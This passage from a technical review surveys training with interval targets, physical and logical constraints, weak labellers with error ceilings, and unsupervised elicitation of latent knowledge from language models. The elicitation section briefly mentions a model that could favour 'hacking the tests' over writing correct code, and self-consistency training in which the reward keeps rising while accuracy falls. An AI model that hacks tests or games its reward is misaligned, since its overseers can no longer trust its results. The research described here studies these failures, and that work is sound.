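where q is the width and p sets the position of the target, from 0 at the lower end to 1 at the upper end. For example, with a target of 50, a width of 20 and p = 0.25, the interval is [45, 65]. In the main experiment, they drew p uniformly between 0 and 1, and q uniformly between 0 and a maximum that was roughly the full range of the targets. The table gives the mean absolute error on test data, averaged over ten runs.

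| Dataset | Projection | Midpoints | Two networks | Pseudo-labels, largest distance | Pseudo-labels, average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.54 | 1.52 | 1.52 |
| Airfoil | 2.46 | 2.65 | 3.41 | 3.31 | 2.42 |
| Concrete | 5.75 | 7.34 | 6.23 | 5.86 | 5.43 |
| Housing | 5.17 | 6.88 | 5.42 | 5.07 | 5.05 |
| Power plant | 3.40 | 3.47 | 3.48 | 3.33 | 3.33 |

Averaging over pseudo-labels gave the lowest error, or tied for it, on every dataset. It took six times as much computation as the plain projection loss but was only slightly more accurate, and on the airfoil data the difference was within the sampling error. The two methods that stay closest to the restricted worst case did less well, and on the airfoil data both had larger errors than midpoint training. The experiments are therefore better evidence for pseudo-labels than for the worst-case argument that led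 to them.

Cheng and colleagues had also found that the projection loss beat training on midpoints, and that its advantage grew with the width of the intervals. They trained networks to estimate age from photographs. With intervals up to 30 years wide, the mean errors were almost the same, at 8.36 years for the projection loss and 8.38 for the best midpoint method. With intervals up to 70 years wide, the errors were 8.92 and 9.53 years. Training on only the lower or only the upper ends gave errors of about 15 to 18 years.

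The best method depends on where the target lies within the interval. When Pukdee and colleagues kept the target within the middle 40% of the interval, midpoint training did best. When they moved the targets towards one end, all the methods got worse, midpoint training most of all. When they put the targets near either end with equal probability, midpoint training again did badly, but the other methods improved. An interval with the target at its lower end rules out everything below the target, and one with the target at its upper end rules out everything above it. Training a smooth model on many intervals of both kinds therefore restricts its predictions to a narrow range.

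They also tested overly cautious intervals by padding both sides. Padding each side by half the width turns [45, 65] into [35, 75]. The midpoint is still 55, and midpoint training performed about as well as before. The other methods lost the information in the original ends, and at this level of padding they did worse than midpoint training. An annotator who widens every interval to be safe therefore removes much of the information the projection loss relies on.

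A developer therefore has to know how the intervals were set. Midpoints are a good choice if whoever set the interval started from a best guess and added a similar margin on each side. If the ends come from separate facts, such as the last time a machine was seen working and the first time it was seen broken, the target may be anywhere between them, and the projection loss or pseudo-labels are usually better.

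### Smoother networks on 18 datasets

Pukdee and colleagues then compared ordinary and smoothness-limited networks on 18 more tabular datasets, training both with the projection loss. They rescaled the targets to a standard deviation of 100 and drew interval widths between 0 and 50. They used separate validation data to choose the learning rate and, for the smoothness-limited networks, to choose m from six values between 1 and 1,024.

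The smoothness-limited networks did better on 14 of the 18 datasets, the ordinary networks did better on two, and neither won on the other two. Pukdee and colleagues counted a win when the two average errors, plus or minus one standard error, did not overlap, which is a lenient test with only five runs per dataset. Of the ordinary networks' two wins, one was by a clear margin (an error of 25.1 against 29.8) and the other was by a negligible 0.005.

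The gain varied widely. On a superconductor dataset, the error fell from 1.46 to 0.54, while on an airline delay dataset it fell only from 39.08 to 38.97. Tuning also covered more settings for the smoothness-limited networks, which gave them extra chances to do well on the validation data. The comparison didn't include networks trained on exact targets, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from narrower intervals and how much from smoothness itself, which can also prevent ordinary networks from overfitting.

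### From simulated to real intervals

In all of these experiments, the researchers made the intervals from known targets, so every interval contained its target. The results therefore don't show how well the methods work with false bounds. Cheng and colleagues leave the case of a target outside its interval to future work. In both papers' simulations, the researchers also chose each interval's width and position without regard to the input. A person estimating ages would probably give wider intervals for some faces than for others, and might consistently guess too low for certain kinds of face. More examples would not average out such an error.

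*Uncertainty-Aware Learning from Multi-Expert Interval Targets* (Alkaee Taleghan, Barrett and colleagues, 2026) uses real intervals from ice charts, in which analysts estimate the fraction of an area covered by sea ice. Up to three national ice services independently charted each of 404 satellite scenes, and they often gave different ranges for the same place.

Suppose one service gives the range [0.2, 0.4] and another gives [0.6, 0.8]. The summed projection loss is lowest, at 0.2, for every prediction between 0.4 and 0.6, so training would favour values that neither service considers plausible. Alkaee Taleghan and colleagues treat the difference as a possible disagreement about how to interpret the image, not necessarily an error by one of the services. They spread each service's estimate evenly over its range, give the services equal weight, and train a network to output the combined distribution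 instead of a single number. They report a mean absolute error 31% lower than with hard labels (single values), and their method also outperformed the interval-regression methods they tested.

Keeping the intervals separate also shows where the uncertainty comes from. In the example, the widths of the two ranges contribute a variance of about 0.003, and the distance between their centres contributes 0.04, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from disagreement between the services. The network didn't reliably learn this division by itself, because very different mixtures can produce the same distribution. Alkaee Taleghan and colleagues added a term to the loss that compares the two parts directly. This raised the correlation between the network's estimate of disagreement and the services' actual disagreement to 0.50, with almost no change in accuracy.

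## Can physical laws, logical rules or known error rates replace labels?

An interval limits one prediction, so developers need a new interval for every training example. A physical law, a logical rule or a limit on how often a source of labels is wrong applies to a whole dataset, so developers have to work it out only once.

### Learning heights from the law of gravity

Stewart and Ermon's experiment with a thrown pillow was an early, small demonstration that a physical law can replace labels. They recorded 65 throws with a laptop webcam, 602 images in all, and trained a small network to estimate heights that follow a parabola across five consecutive frames. The network can't do this by memorising a parabola, because it estimates the height in each frame without seeing the other four, so its estimates can vary only if they depend on the images.

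The loss is the sum of the gaps between the five outputs and the nearest parabola that gravity allows. Training finds this parabola in three steps:

1. Subtract gravity's contribution from each output. This contribution depends only on the time of the frame.
2. Fit a straight line to the results by least squares. Its slope and intercept represent the unknown starting speed and height.
3. Add gravity's contribution back, which turns the line into a parabola.

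Suppose four of the five outputs lie on a valid parabola, but the output for the third frame is 0.10 metres too high. The fitted parabola then rises by 0.02 metres, which leaves a gap of 0.08 metres at the third frame and 0.02 at each of the others. The loss is the sum of these gaps, 0.16. Training lowers the third output and raises the other four slightly until the gaps close.

To evaluate the network, Stewart and Ermon measured the pillow's height in pixels in images not used for training. The network's outputs had a correlation of 90.1% with these measurements, while random outputs would have scored 12.1%. A network trained on measured heights reached 94.5%, but its task was somewhat easier because it predicted the height in pixels directly and didn't have to allow for the pillow's distance from the camera.

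Correlation does not depend on the offset or scale of the outputs. The score can't depend on the offset because the constraint doesn't determine it, but a score that doesn't depend on scale can hide a mistake. For example, the formula printed in the paper omits the usual factor of ½ before the acceleration. A network trained on the formula as printed would output heights at twice their true scale, but its correlation would be the same.

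### Trivial solutions

When training included the bonus for spread and the range penalty, which together rule out a constant output, the network's predicted positions for the walking man had a 95.4% correlation with the measured ones. The same network trained on labels reached only 80.5% on test images, despite scoring 99.8% on its training images. Stewart and Ermon attribute this to overfitting to a dataset of only 11 walks, and they expect a well-trained supervised network to be nearly perfect. The comparison is therefore poor evidence that training with a constraint can work better than training on labels.

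Stewart and Ermon's scoring method also makes the result look better, because they fitted a separate scale and offset to each walk before measuring the correlation. The network could have mirrored the positions in one scene, or placed the same spot at 3 in one scene and at 7 in another, without lowering its score. They acknowledge that this measure doesn't demonstrate a complete solution to locating the man.

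The third experiment used a logical rule. The images contained up to four video-game characters, and every image that contained Peach also contained Mario. One network had to detect Peach and another had to detect Mario. The rule required the Mario network to output yes whenever the Peach network did. Both networks can satisfy this rule by outputting yes for every image.

To prevent this, Stewart and Ermon added three terms to the loss. One encouraged the networks to give the same answer when an image was flipped, and the other two encouraged answers that varied between images. Learning failed if they removed any of the three.

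Even with these terms, another set of wrong answers satisfied the rule as well as the correct ones did. The Mario network could report Mario when neither character was there, miss him when he appeared without Peach, and get him right when both appeared. Stewart and Ermon ruled this out by making each network base its answer on one small region of the image, and by making the Mario network use a different region if the Peach network had found something. One small region is enough to recognise Mario, but it can't show that both characters are absent from the whole image. With these changes, the networks described all 128 test images correctly.

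Each of these additions assumes something more about the answers. The bonus for spread assumes that the man crosses the frame. If he stood still, it would reward the network for responding to flickering light or anything else that changed between frames. Developers also have to notice a trivial solution before they can exclude it. They can easily spot a constant output without labels, but someone has to look at the images to discover that the Mario network is wrong.

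Constraints are also harder to write for complicated outputs, such as the movements of a walking person's joints. *Adversarial Constraint Learning for Structured Prediction* (Ren, Stewart and colleagues, 2018) instead learned the constraint from examples of valid outputs. In one experiment, a network learned to track a pendulum in a video of 170 images. A simulator produced realistic swings, and a second network learned to distinguish them from the tracker's outputs over five frames. The tracker learned to produce outputs that the second network couldn't distinguish from the simulated swings. A constant output would fail this test because the simulated pendulum always moves, so the method doesn't need a separate bonus for spread.

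The tracker's outputs had a correlation of 96.3% with the true positions, compared with 96.6% for a network trained with hand-written constraints. Neither network used labels. But the simulator contained information about this particular video, because Ren and colleagues had watched it to estimate how long a swing took.

### Labellers with a limited number of mistakes

Many tasks have no law to rely on, but developers may have rules of thumb, older models or databases that can label examples, though with some mistakes. Researchers call these sources weak labellers. *SALUS* (2026) uses weak labellers to look for errors in collections of questions paired with database queries. *Weakly Supervised Quantum Error Mitigation* (2026) builds them from physical signals, such as a quantum computer's calibration data. Both papers describe the usual approach of estimating each labeller's accuracy from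 the pattern of agreement among the labellers. These estimates can be too high when labellers make the same mistakes.

Arachie and Huang instead start from upper limits on the labellers' error rates. Suppose labellers A and B give yes-or-no labels to ten items and disagree on four. The number of disagreements doesn't show which labeller is better. But suppose a developer also knows that A is wrong at most once and B at most three times. Exactly one of them is wrong on each disputed item, so they make four mistakes there, the most the limits allow. The six labels they agree on must therefore be right. A is wrong on exactly one of the four disputed items, so only four of the 1,024 possible labellings remain.

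More generally, two labellers with ceilings of a and b mistakes who disagree on d items can both be wrong on at most (a + b − d)/2 items. If A's ceiling were 2, the six agreed labels would still be right, because the four disputed items account for four of the five allowed mistakes and a shared mistake would need two more. The number of possible labellings would rise from 4 to 10. If A's ceiling were 0, no labelling would fit. But if the original ceilings were false, and A was wrong on three of the disputed items and B on one, the calculation would still leave four labellings, all of them wrong.

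Arachie and Huang's method, adversarial label learning, trains a classifier against the worst labelling that the ceilings permit:

minimise over classifiers the largest average error over all permitted labellings.

If the ceilings are true, the correct labels are among the permitted ones, so the classifier's error on the training items can't exceed this worst case. Arachie and Huang let each label be a probability between 0 and 1, which turns the search for the worst labelling into a linear programme, an optimisation problem that can be solved efficiently. In practice, they alternate between small updates to the classifier that reduce its error against the current labels and small updates to the labels that increase that error. Lagrangian weights keep the labels within the limits.

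In the example, following A on every item is safest, because it gives exactly one mistake whichever of the four labellings is true. Averaging the two labellers leaves four ties, and breaking them at random gives two mistakes on average. If the developer added a copy of B, a majority vote would follow B on all four disputed items and make three mistakes. The copy doesn't change the worst-case calculation, because it only repeats B's ceiling.

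Arachie and Huang tested this protection on recordings of fetal heart rates by adding more and more copies of a poor labeller. Averaging became steadily less accurate and another method dropped to chance, while their own method's accuracy stayed relatively stable. On the same dataset, however, their classifier was right only 80.3% of the time, while one labeller alone was right 94.6% of the time. The way they count mistakes may partly explain this gap. When a labeller gives the right label a probability of 70%, they count 0.3 of a mistake, so the ceiling on a labeller's error rate can be loose even when its preferred answer is nearly always right.

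On most of the other tasks, the classifier did better than its labellers. Arachie and Huang trained one classifier to tell pictures of dresses from sneakers, with three labellers that each used a single pixel and were right 51% to 75% of the time. The classifier was right 99.6% of the time. The ceilings probably don't explain all of this gain, because the classifier used every pixel and the two kinds of picture look very different.

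These experiments also used real labels to build the labellers and measure their error rates. Arachie and Huang then assumed that every labeller had an error rate of at most 30%. For dresses and sneakers, accuracy stayed at 99.6% even though two of the three labellers had error rates above 30%. For the heart-rate recordings, accuracy with three labellers fell from 80.3% to 65.7%.

*Constrained Labeling for Weakly Supervised Learning* (Arachie and Huang, 2020) proposed a simpler method without an adversary. It treats the error rates as exact values instead of ceilings, and adjusts random starting labels until each labeller's error rate matches its stated value as closely as possible. Arachie and Huang average the labels from three random starts, and developers can then train any classifier on the averaged labels. In the ten-item example, averaging over many starts would give A's label a 75%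 probability on each of the four disputed items, because A is right on three of them.

They also prove a lower limit on the distance between any permitted labelling and one that is wrong everywhere. This limit tends to rise as developers add labellers that are not copies or combinations of existing ones, and as the labellers' error rates move away from 50%.

In a test with ten labellers, nine of them noisy copies of the first, majority voting and a method based on agreement both reached 50.4% accuracy, about the same as guessing. Arachie and Huang's method reached 63.0% when they assumed a 40% error rate for every labeller, and 67.5% with the true rates. It handled the copies better than the other two methods but couldn't make up for the missing information, since training on real labels gave 99.7%. With ten independent labellers, Arachie and Huang's method, using the assumed rate, and the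 agreement-based method both reached 97.8%.

A single probability such as 75% can hide how little the ceilings determine. In the example, the ceilings allow A to be either right or wrong on any one disputed item. In *Reliable Programmatic Weak Supervision with Confidence Intervals for Label Probabilities*, Álvarez, Mazuelas and colleagues (2025) therefore consider a set of distributions that fit the labellers' information, and report a confidence interval for each label's probability.

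### Making the classifier obey the ceilings

Adversarial label learning applies the ceilings to the possible labels, but the classifier may violate them. For example, a classifier that follows A on every item disagrees with B four times, while the correct labels disagree with B at most three times. In *Learning from Weak Labelers as Constraints*, Agrawal, Pukdee and colleagues (2025) look for the simplest classifier that disagrees with each labeller no more often than its ceiling allows. In the example, such a classifier must output one of the four remaining labellings. If a simple rule fits only one of them, training will favour that one, so the items' features can help to choose among the labellings that the ceilings allow. Labellers may also abstain, and each ceiling then covers only the items its labeller labels.

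Because a count of disagreements is hard to train on, the practical version of the method limits the expected number of disagreements, calculated from the classifier's probabilities. It repeats three steps:

1. For each labeller, average the probabilities that the classifier gives to that labeller's answers.
2. If the average is lower than the ceiling requires, multiply those probabilities by a common factor and rescale so that each item's probabilities add up to 1. The results are called soft labels.
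3. Train the classifier briefly on the soft labels.

Suppose a labeller is wrong at most 20% of the time, but the classifier gives each of the labeller's answers a probability of 50%. The average probability has to rise to 80%, which requires multiplying the odds of each answer by 4. Agrawal and colleagues use a faster approximation that multiplies the odds by 2.2 in this case and raises the average to 69%. Later rounds can bring it closer to 80%.

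They prove that wherever all the classifiers that meet the ceilings agree, the best possible classifier gives the same answer, provided that it also meets the ceilings and belongs to the class under consideration. In the ten-item example, this covers the six agreed items.

Conflicts between labellers can also tighten the guarantee. Suppose one labeller marks 60 messages as spam and another marks 60 as legitimate. They conflict on 20, so they cover 100 messages, and each is wrong on 12. A classifier that meets the ceilings disagrees with the two labellers at most 24 times in total, and so do the correct labels. Adding these two totals gives a limit of 48 classifier errors. But on each of the 20 conflicting messages, the classifier must disagree with one labeller, which leaves at most four disagreements elsewhere. The same is true of the correct labels. The classifier can therefore be wrong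 on the 20 conflicting messages and at most eight others, or 28 in total.

Agrawal and colleagues tested the method on eight text-classification datasets. They used 100 labelled examples to estimate the ceilings and to tune all the methods, so the table includes a classifier trained only on those 100 labels. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | Majority vote | 100 labels only | Labellers with ceilings | All training labels |
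|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bioresponse | 56.4 | 64.2 | 62.6 | 75.4 |
| CDR | 68.4 | 59.9 | 67.9 | 80.7 |
| Chemprot | 52.6 | 35.9 | 53.3 | 80.1 |
| IMDB | 75.7 | 64.3 | 72.5 | 81.4 |
| Semeval | 65.3 | 59.6 | 79.4 | 82.9 |
| TREC | 37.3 | 52.1 | 63.1 | 66.9 |
| Yelp | 69.1 | 73.4 | 75.3 | 87.0 |
| YouTube | 82.2 | 80.9 | 90.2 | 89.7 |

The method beat majority voting on six datasets, and it beat the classifier trained on 100 labels on seven. Its accuracy came close to or slightly exceeded that of training on all the labels on YouTube and TREC, but was 27 points lower on Chemprot. A single ceiling for all labellers, tuned on the 100 examples, also worked well. When Agrawal and colleagues added random errors to the ceilings, accuracy fell gradually as the errors grew. The results are good evidence that rough ceilings can help get more accuracy from a few labels, but they don't show how well the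 method would work without any.

### Penalties, samples and projections

Developers also have to choose how to enforce a constraint during training. Song and Lee (2024), in *An Analysis under a Unified Formulation of Learning Algorithms with Output Constraints*, compared methods on three language tasks, where the models learned from both labels and constraints. They classified the methods by how each one measures a violation, which outputs it checks, and how it combines the constraint with the main loss.

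Soft logic is one way to measure a violation. It replaces true and false with degrees between 0 and 1. Suppose every science-fiction book must also count as fiction, but a model gives a book a 90% probability of being science fiction and only a 60% probability of being fiction. One form of soft logic scores this as a violation of 0.3, the difference between the two. Training can remove the violation by raising the probability of fiction or lowering the probability of science fiction, so a model could satisfy the rule by never predicting science fiction. The labels for the main task discourage this solution.

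The alternative to soft logic is to have the model produce an actual output, run a program that checks it, and use reinforcement learning to make violations less likely. This also works for rules that are hard to express in soft logic. In one of Song and Lee's tasks, the output had to contain exactly three times as many b's as the input. The reward can be all-or-nothing or depend on the size of the violation. Training can check either the model's most likely output or a random sample of outputs. With soft logic, it can also use all the probabilities at once.

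The simplest way to combine the two losses is a penalty with a fixed weight. The weight can also grow during training. Song and Lee proposed a third option, gradient projection. A gradient describes how a loss changes with the model's parameters, and therefore which way to adjust them. Suppose the step that reduces the main loss would change two parameters by (3, −1), and the step for the constraint would change them by (0, 1). The steps conflict over the second parameter. Gradient projection removes the conflicting part of the main loss's step, leaving (3, 0), which no longer undoes progress on the constraint.

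One of the tasks was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The constraints included rules such as "if A contradicts B, then B contradicts A". Without constraints, the model was right 65.1% of the time and violated the rules in 20.8% of cases. A fixed penalty using all the probabilities reduced violations to 2.0%, and the best version of gradient projection reduced them to 1.2%. Accuracy barely changed, at 65.2% with either method, which is possible because consistent answers can still be wrong.

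On the task of counting b's, the constraint improved the answers too. With ten sampled outputs and rewards that depended on the size of the violation, accuracy rose from 67.3% to 78.1% with a fixed penalty and to 80.9% with gradient projection. Violations fell from 28.9% to 15.4% and 12.9% respectively, but these figures varied widely between runs, so the difference between the two methods is uncertain. When gradient projection was used with checks on only the most likely output, more than 90% of outputs violated the rule.

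Song and Lee conclude that sampling and two of their three versions of gradient projection work best. Part of this comparison uses the five best results for each method, which favours methods with a few lucky results. They did not test any large language models.

More recent work often uses another kind of projection, which changes the output itself. If a model prices a bond at 98.00 when the dealer's quotes are 99.20 and 99.80, projection moves the price to 99.20, the nearest permitted value.

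*ENFORCE* (2025) compares this approach with a penalty on a regression task. With the penalty, 4% of outputs still violated the upper limit, while projection brought every output within the limits, up to a small tolerance, with similar accuracy. Developers can instead add projection only after training, but the network then hasn't learned to allow for the correction. In an experiment in *Pinet* (2025), projecting during training as well improved solution quality about tenfold and made no difference to how well the solutions met the constraints.

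Projection during training has its own drawbacks. *Learning to Price Electricity for Optimal Demand Response* (2026) notes that the projection step generally isn't differentiable, which complicates training, and that a network may overfit by relying on the correction. Projection can also be slow, because complicated constraints often require several correction steps for each output, and training has to calculate how the network affects each step.

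Aebersold, Massoudi and Fuge (2026), in *Only Project Once*, found that one correction step during training is enough. They use it mainly to identify which constraints are hard to repair. They raise the penalty on a constraint if a violation remains after the step, and lower it if the remaining violation is below a set tolerance. The penalty applies to the network's uncorrected output, so the network has to learn most of the constraint itself. When the trained network is in use, up to ten correction steps remove the remaining violations.

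On six synthetic problems, all the new method's outputs met the constraints, and its solutions were as good as or better than those of most competing methods. A network trained with penalties alone and corrected afterwards also met the constraints almost perfectly, but its solutions were generally much worse. On a power-grid benchmark, the new method trained 2.5 times faster than an established one. Aebersold and colleagues also describe a weakness in methods that apply many correction steps during training. If the steps remove every violation, the network can no longer learn from the constraint.

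In their problems, the network still has a known objective to learn from, and in the regression task it also has targets, whereas the pillow network had only the constraint. If Stewart and Ermon had replaced its five outputs with the nearest parabola before computing the loss, the loss would have been zero from the start, whatever the images contained. Even a network that gave every image the same height would have had zero loss, although the original loss penalises it. Their method works because it trains the network on the distance between its uncorrected outputs and the parabola.

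## Can consistency alone recover what a language model knows?

Even when no one can grade a model's answers, developers may know how those answers must relate to one another. For example, a claim and its negation can't both be true. This kind of constraint can apply to questions that no physical law settles, such as whether a film review is positive or an answer is honest.

A language model learns to predict human text, so it may output a common misconception even if its network contains information that would identify the correct answer. Researchers use "knowledge" as shorthand for this information. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns, Ye and colleagues proposed looking for it in the model's activations, the intermediate numbers that the network computes to produce its output. Their method, contrast-consistent search, requires yes-or-no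 questions but not their correct answers.

### A statement and its negation

The method has four steps:

1. Write each question with both answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Run the model on both texts and record its activations at the end of each.
3. Subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. Otherwise, the clearest difference between the two groups would be the final word.
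4. Train a probe, a small classifier that converts the activations into a probability that the text is true.

Let p⁺ be the probe's probability for the "Yes" text and p⁻ its probability for the "No" text. Training minimises the average over all questions of the sum of two terms:

consistency loss = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))²

confidence loss = min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve this trivially by outputting 0.5 for every text, but its confidence loss would be 0.25. A probe that always outputs 0 would minimise the confidence loss, but its consistency loss would be 1. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the consistency loss is 0.01 and the confidence loss is 0.04. The probe averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ to get 0.85, which counts as "yes".

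The loss doesn't determine whether a high output means "true" or "false". Burns and colleagues scored both readings against the correct answers and reported the better one, so this step used labels, but only to choose between the two readings. They also describe a way to choose without labels, using statements joined by "and".

Across five models and ten datasets, the probes were right 71.2% of the time. The models' direct answers were right 67.2% of the time, after an adjustment that made half of them "yes". Probes trained on correct answers reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting each prompt with questions answered incorrectly. Most models were unaffected, but the accuracy of one model's direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The probe's accuracy on that model rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%, so the model's activations contained better information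 than its output.

### Any yes/no feature fits

Burns and colleagues expected few features other than truth to satisfy these conditions. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes/no feature of the questions satisfies them. Let h be any such feature, with the value 1 or 0 for each question, and suppose the probe outputs p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. Then

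consistency loss = (h − (1 − (1 − h)))² = 0

confidence loss = min(h, 1 − h)² = 0.

Suppose the task is to decide whether film reviews are positive, and someone adds the word "Shed" to the end of a random half of the reviews and "Banana" to the end of the rest. A probe could output 1 for "positive" and 0 for "negative" when a review ends in "Shed", and the reverse when it ends in "Banana". The two probabilities always add up to 1 and neither is near one half, so the loss is zero even though the probe ignores the reviews themselves. Its answers also vary between reviews, so a bonus for spread, like the one for the walking man, would not rule it out.

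A set of 1,000 questions has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sets of yes-or-no answers, and every one of them has a zero-loss probe. The two conditions therefore don't help identify which set matches what the model knows. A second theorem covers probes that are less than certain. Replacing a probe's probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 with 0.1 and 0.8 reverses its answer to a question, but the loss stays the same if it treats high and low probabilities alike, as a corrected version does.

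These theorems don't prove that a real probe can compute every feature. A linear probe, which only takes a weighted sum of activations, can't use the word "Shed" alone, because the word appears in both texts of a pair and would push both probabilities in the same direction. The probe needs activations that reflect the combination of the added word and the proposed answer. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested which features probes find in practice.

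With ordinary prompts, probes on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, classified film reviews accurately. When the researchers added "Banana" or "Shed" to the prompts, accuracy on the reviews fell to chance (50%). Many of the probes instead identified the added word every time, and these differed from the other probes only in their random starting values.

In a more realistic version, the prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then stated her randomly chosen opinion of the review. The probes predicted Alice's opinion rather than whether the review was positive. With a model trained to follow instructions, the effect was equally clear only when the prompt repeated her opinion emphatically.

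In another experiment, the prompt did not state Alice's opinion. The task was to identify the topic of a text, and the examples in the prompt showed Alice answering correctly except when the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the contrast-consistent probes gave the wrong answer that Alice would have given. They remained accurate on other topics, so they had not failed to learn the task.

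Farquhar and colleagues also compared the method with principal component analysis, which ignores consistency and finds the direction in which the differences between paired activations vary most. The two methods agreed more often than their accuracies alone would explain. An earlier analysis of Burns and colleagues' results found that the simpler method was 97% to 98% as effective. Consistency therefore had little effect on which answer was selected. The probes mostly found whichever feature training could pick out most easily from the activations.

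More logical rules would exclude features such as the added words, but they might not isolate the truth. Representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict text from the internet, and those beliefs can also be consistent. Burns has suggested that a model may have only a few truth-like features, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues expect many. Their experiments don't settle this, because the probes may not have found Alice's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes in the film-review test could have been detecting whether the proposed answer matched the word used for Alice's opinion.

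### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, added a requirement that depends on more than logic. Their method, internal coherence maximization, searches for a set of labels that don't contradict one another and that the model can predict from one another. With x for an example, y for its label and α for a weight, the score of a set of labels is

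α · (sum over i of log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples)) − number of contradictions.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims: honesty is more harmless than lying, lying is more harmless than honesty, writing correct code is more harmless than hacking the tests, and hacking the tests is more harmless than writing correct code. There are 16 ways to label these claims true or false. The two claims in each pair contradict each other, so they must have opposite labels, which leaves four ways. Two of these treat the honest behaviour as more harmless in one pair and the dishonest behaviour as more harmless in the other, so they don't follow a single concept and the model can't easily predict one label from the rest. The other two are the correct labels and their reverse. The model's associations with the word "harmless" make the correct labels more likely.

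Scoring every possible set of labels is impossible for thousands of examples, so the search starts with about eight random labels and adds or changes one at a time. It gives an example the label the model rates most likely given the other labels, repairs any contradictions, and keeps the change if the score improves. It sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, though less often as the search continues. Developers then train the model on the finished labels or put them in its prompt as examples.

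The table gives the percentage accuracy of models trained on these labels. The reference labels came from crowdworkers for comparing replies and were the correct answers for the other tasks. For contrast-consistent search, the table gives the result from the network's best layer, which the researchers could identify only by using the correct answers.

| Task | Reference labels | Label search | Contrast-consistent search |
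|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school maths problem correct? | 78.1 | 77.0 | 67.0 |
| Is this answer true, or a common misconception? | 92.0 | 90.9 | 63.0 |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5 | 68.0 | 53.0 |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 80.5 | 79.7 | not reported |

The blog task tests whether the method can exceed human judgement. Five human annotators were right only about 60% of the time, so the method's 79.7% accuracy can't come from copying what people would guess.

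Wen and colleagues also used a faster version of the search to label 5,000 pairs of outputs. They trained a reward model on the labelled pairs, then used that model to train an assistant based on Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant matched one trained with Anthropic's production-quality human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and coding. These scores came from another reward model, so they are not direct evidence of what people would prefer.

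Wen and colleagues show that the method fails when the intended concept isn't prominent in the model. They built a task in which the poem that mentioned the sun always counted as better, but they told the model only to choose the better poem. The method did no better than guessing, because nothing in the model connected quality with the sun. They also expect people to keep writing the principles that a model should follow and checking that the model interprets them as intended.

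### How much comes from the search?

In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested which parts of the method matter. They first put a few examples with random labels in the prompt. This recovered 53% to 93% of the gap between accuracy with no examples and accuracy with many correct ones. For instance, if those accuracies were 60% and 80%, random labels would give between about 71% and 79%. Much of the improvement from correct examples therefore came from making the task and the answer format clear to the model.

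They then used the model's own predictions as examples for the next round and removed contradictions after each round. This recovered 83% to 100% of the gap. The method does not directly optimise how well the labels predict one another, although reusing predictions tends to improve that.

The misconceptions task was also flawed because its consistency rule grouped the answers to each question by their true labels. One question asks for the largest European city that doesn't host its national government, and the wrong answers include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg. The rule required all four to have the same label, so a model that recognised any one of them as wrong would also label the other three correctly. The 90.9% in the table may therefore depend partly on correct labels that the method was not supposed to have.

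When Shrivastava and colleagues ran Wen and colleagues' code, they couldn't reproduce the original results. On the task of comparing replies, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. Without correct answers, a developer wouldn't have known when to stop the search. Wen and colleagues confirmed that the settings were the same, and other researchers reported similar problems.

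With about 30,000 training examples instead of 2,000, training on correct labels improved accuracy by about 10 percentage points. The simple unsupervised methods mostly didn't improve, and some fell to near chance. Shrivastava and colleagues did not test the full label search at this size. Correct labels probably helped more because a large set of them can teach a model something new, while labels from the model itself can only bring out what it already contains.

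*Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement* (2025) is more optimistic. It treats internal consistency as a measurable proxy for quality and argues that reducing inconsistency can provably improve a model. But a model can also become more consistent by settling on a wrong answer. Suppose it gives the same wrong answer in six attempts out of ten and the right one in four. If developers train it to give the majority answer, the wrong answer becomes more common.

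*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) reports this kind of failure for methods that reward a model's agreement with itself or its confidence. Training on majority answers at first worked as well as training on correct ones, but later accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. The early gains depended on the model's initial confidence matching correctness. In a similar experiment in *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), researchers removed the wrong majority answers from training, which required knowing the correct ones. Performance then remained stable, so the wrong answers were probably the main cause of the collapse.

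### Competing features

The same search can recover viewpoints that contradict one another. In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) used it to label survey questions with the views of particular countries and American political groups. With these labels as examples in its prompt, the model predicted a country's most common answers with 71.7% accuracy, compared with 71.2% when the labels came from the real surveys. For political groups, the figures were 81.9% and 81.0%.

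Labels for both Democrats and Republicans significantly improved the predictions, even though the two groups disagree on many questions. This supports Farquhar and colleagues' argument that a model can represent several consistent sets of beliefs. When Mahbub and colleagues made the labels less consistent but equally accurate, results on both surveys fell by about eight points. Consistency therefore helps labels convey a viewpoint to the model, whatever that viewpoint is. The method did not significantly improve predictions for Nigeria, Russia or political independents.

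In those experiments, the prompt selected the viewpoint by naming the group. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, found that the prompt can't always do this. They took statements by politicians and others that fact-checkers had rated, and asked whether each was factually correct. Almost every method they tested gave labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. When they asked about political leaning instead, the same methods worked as intended.

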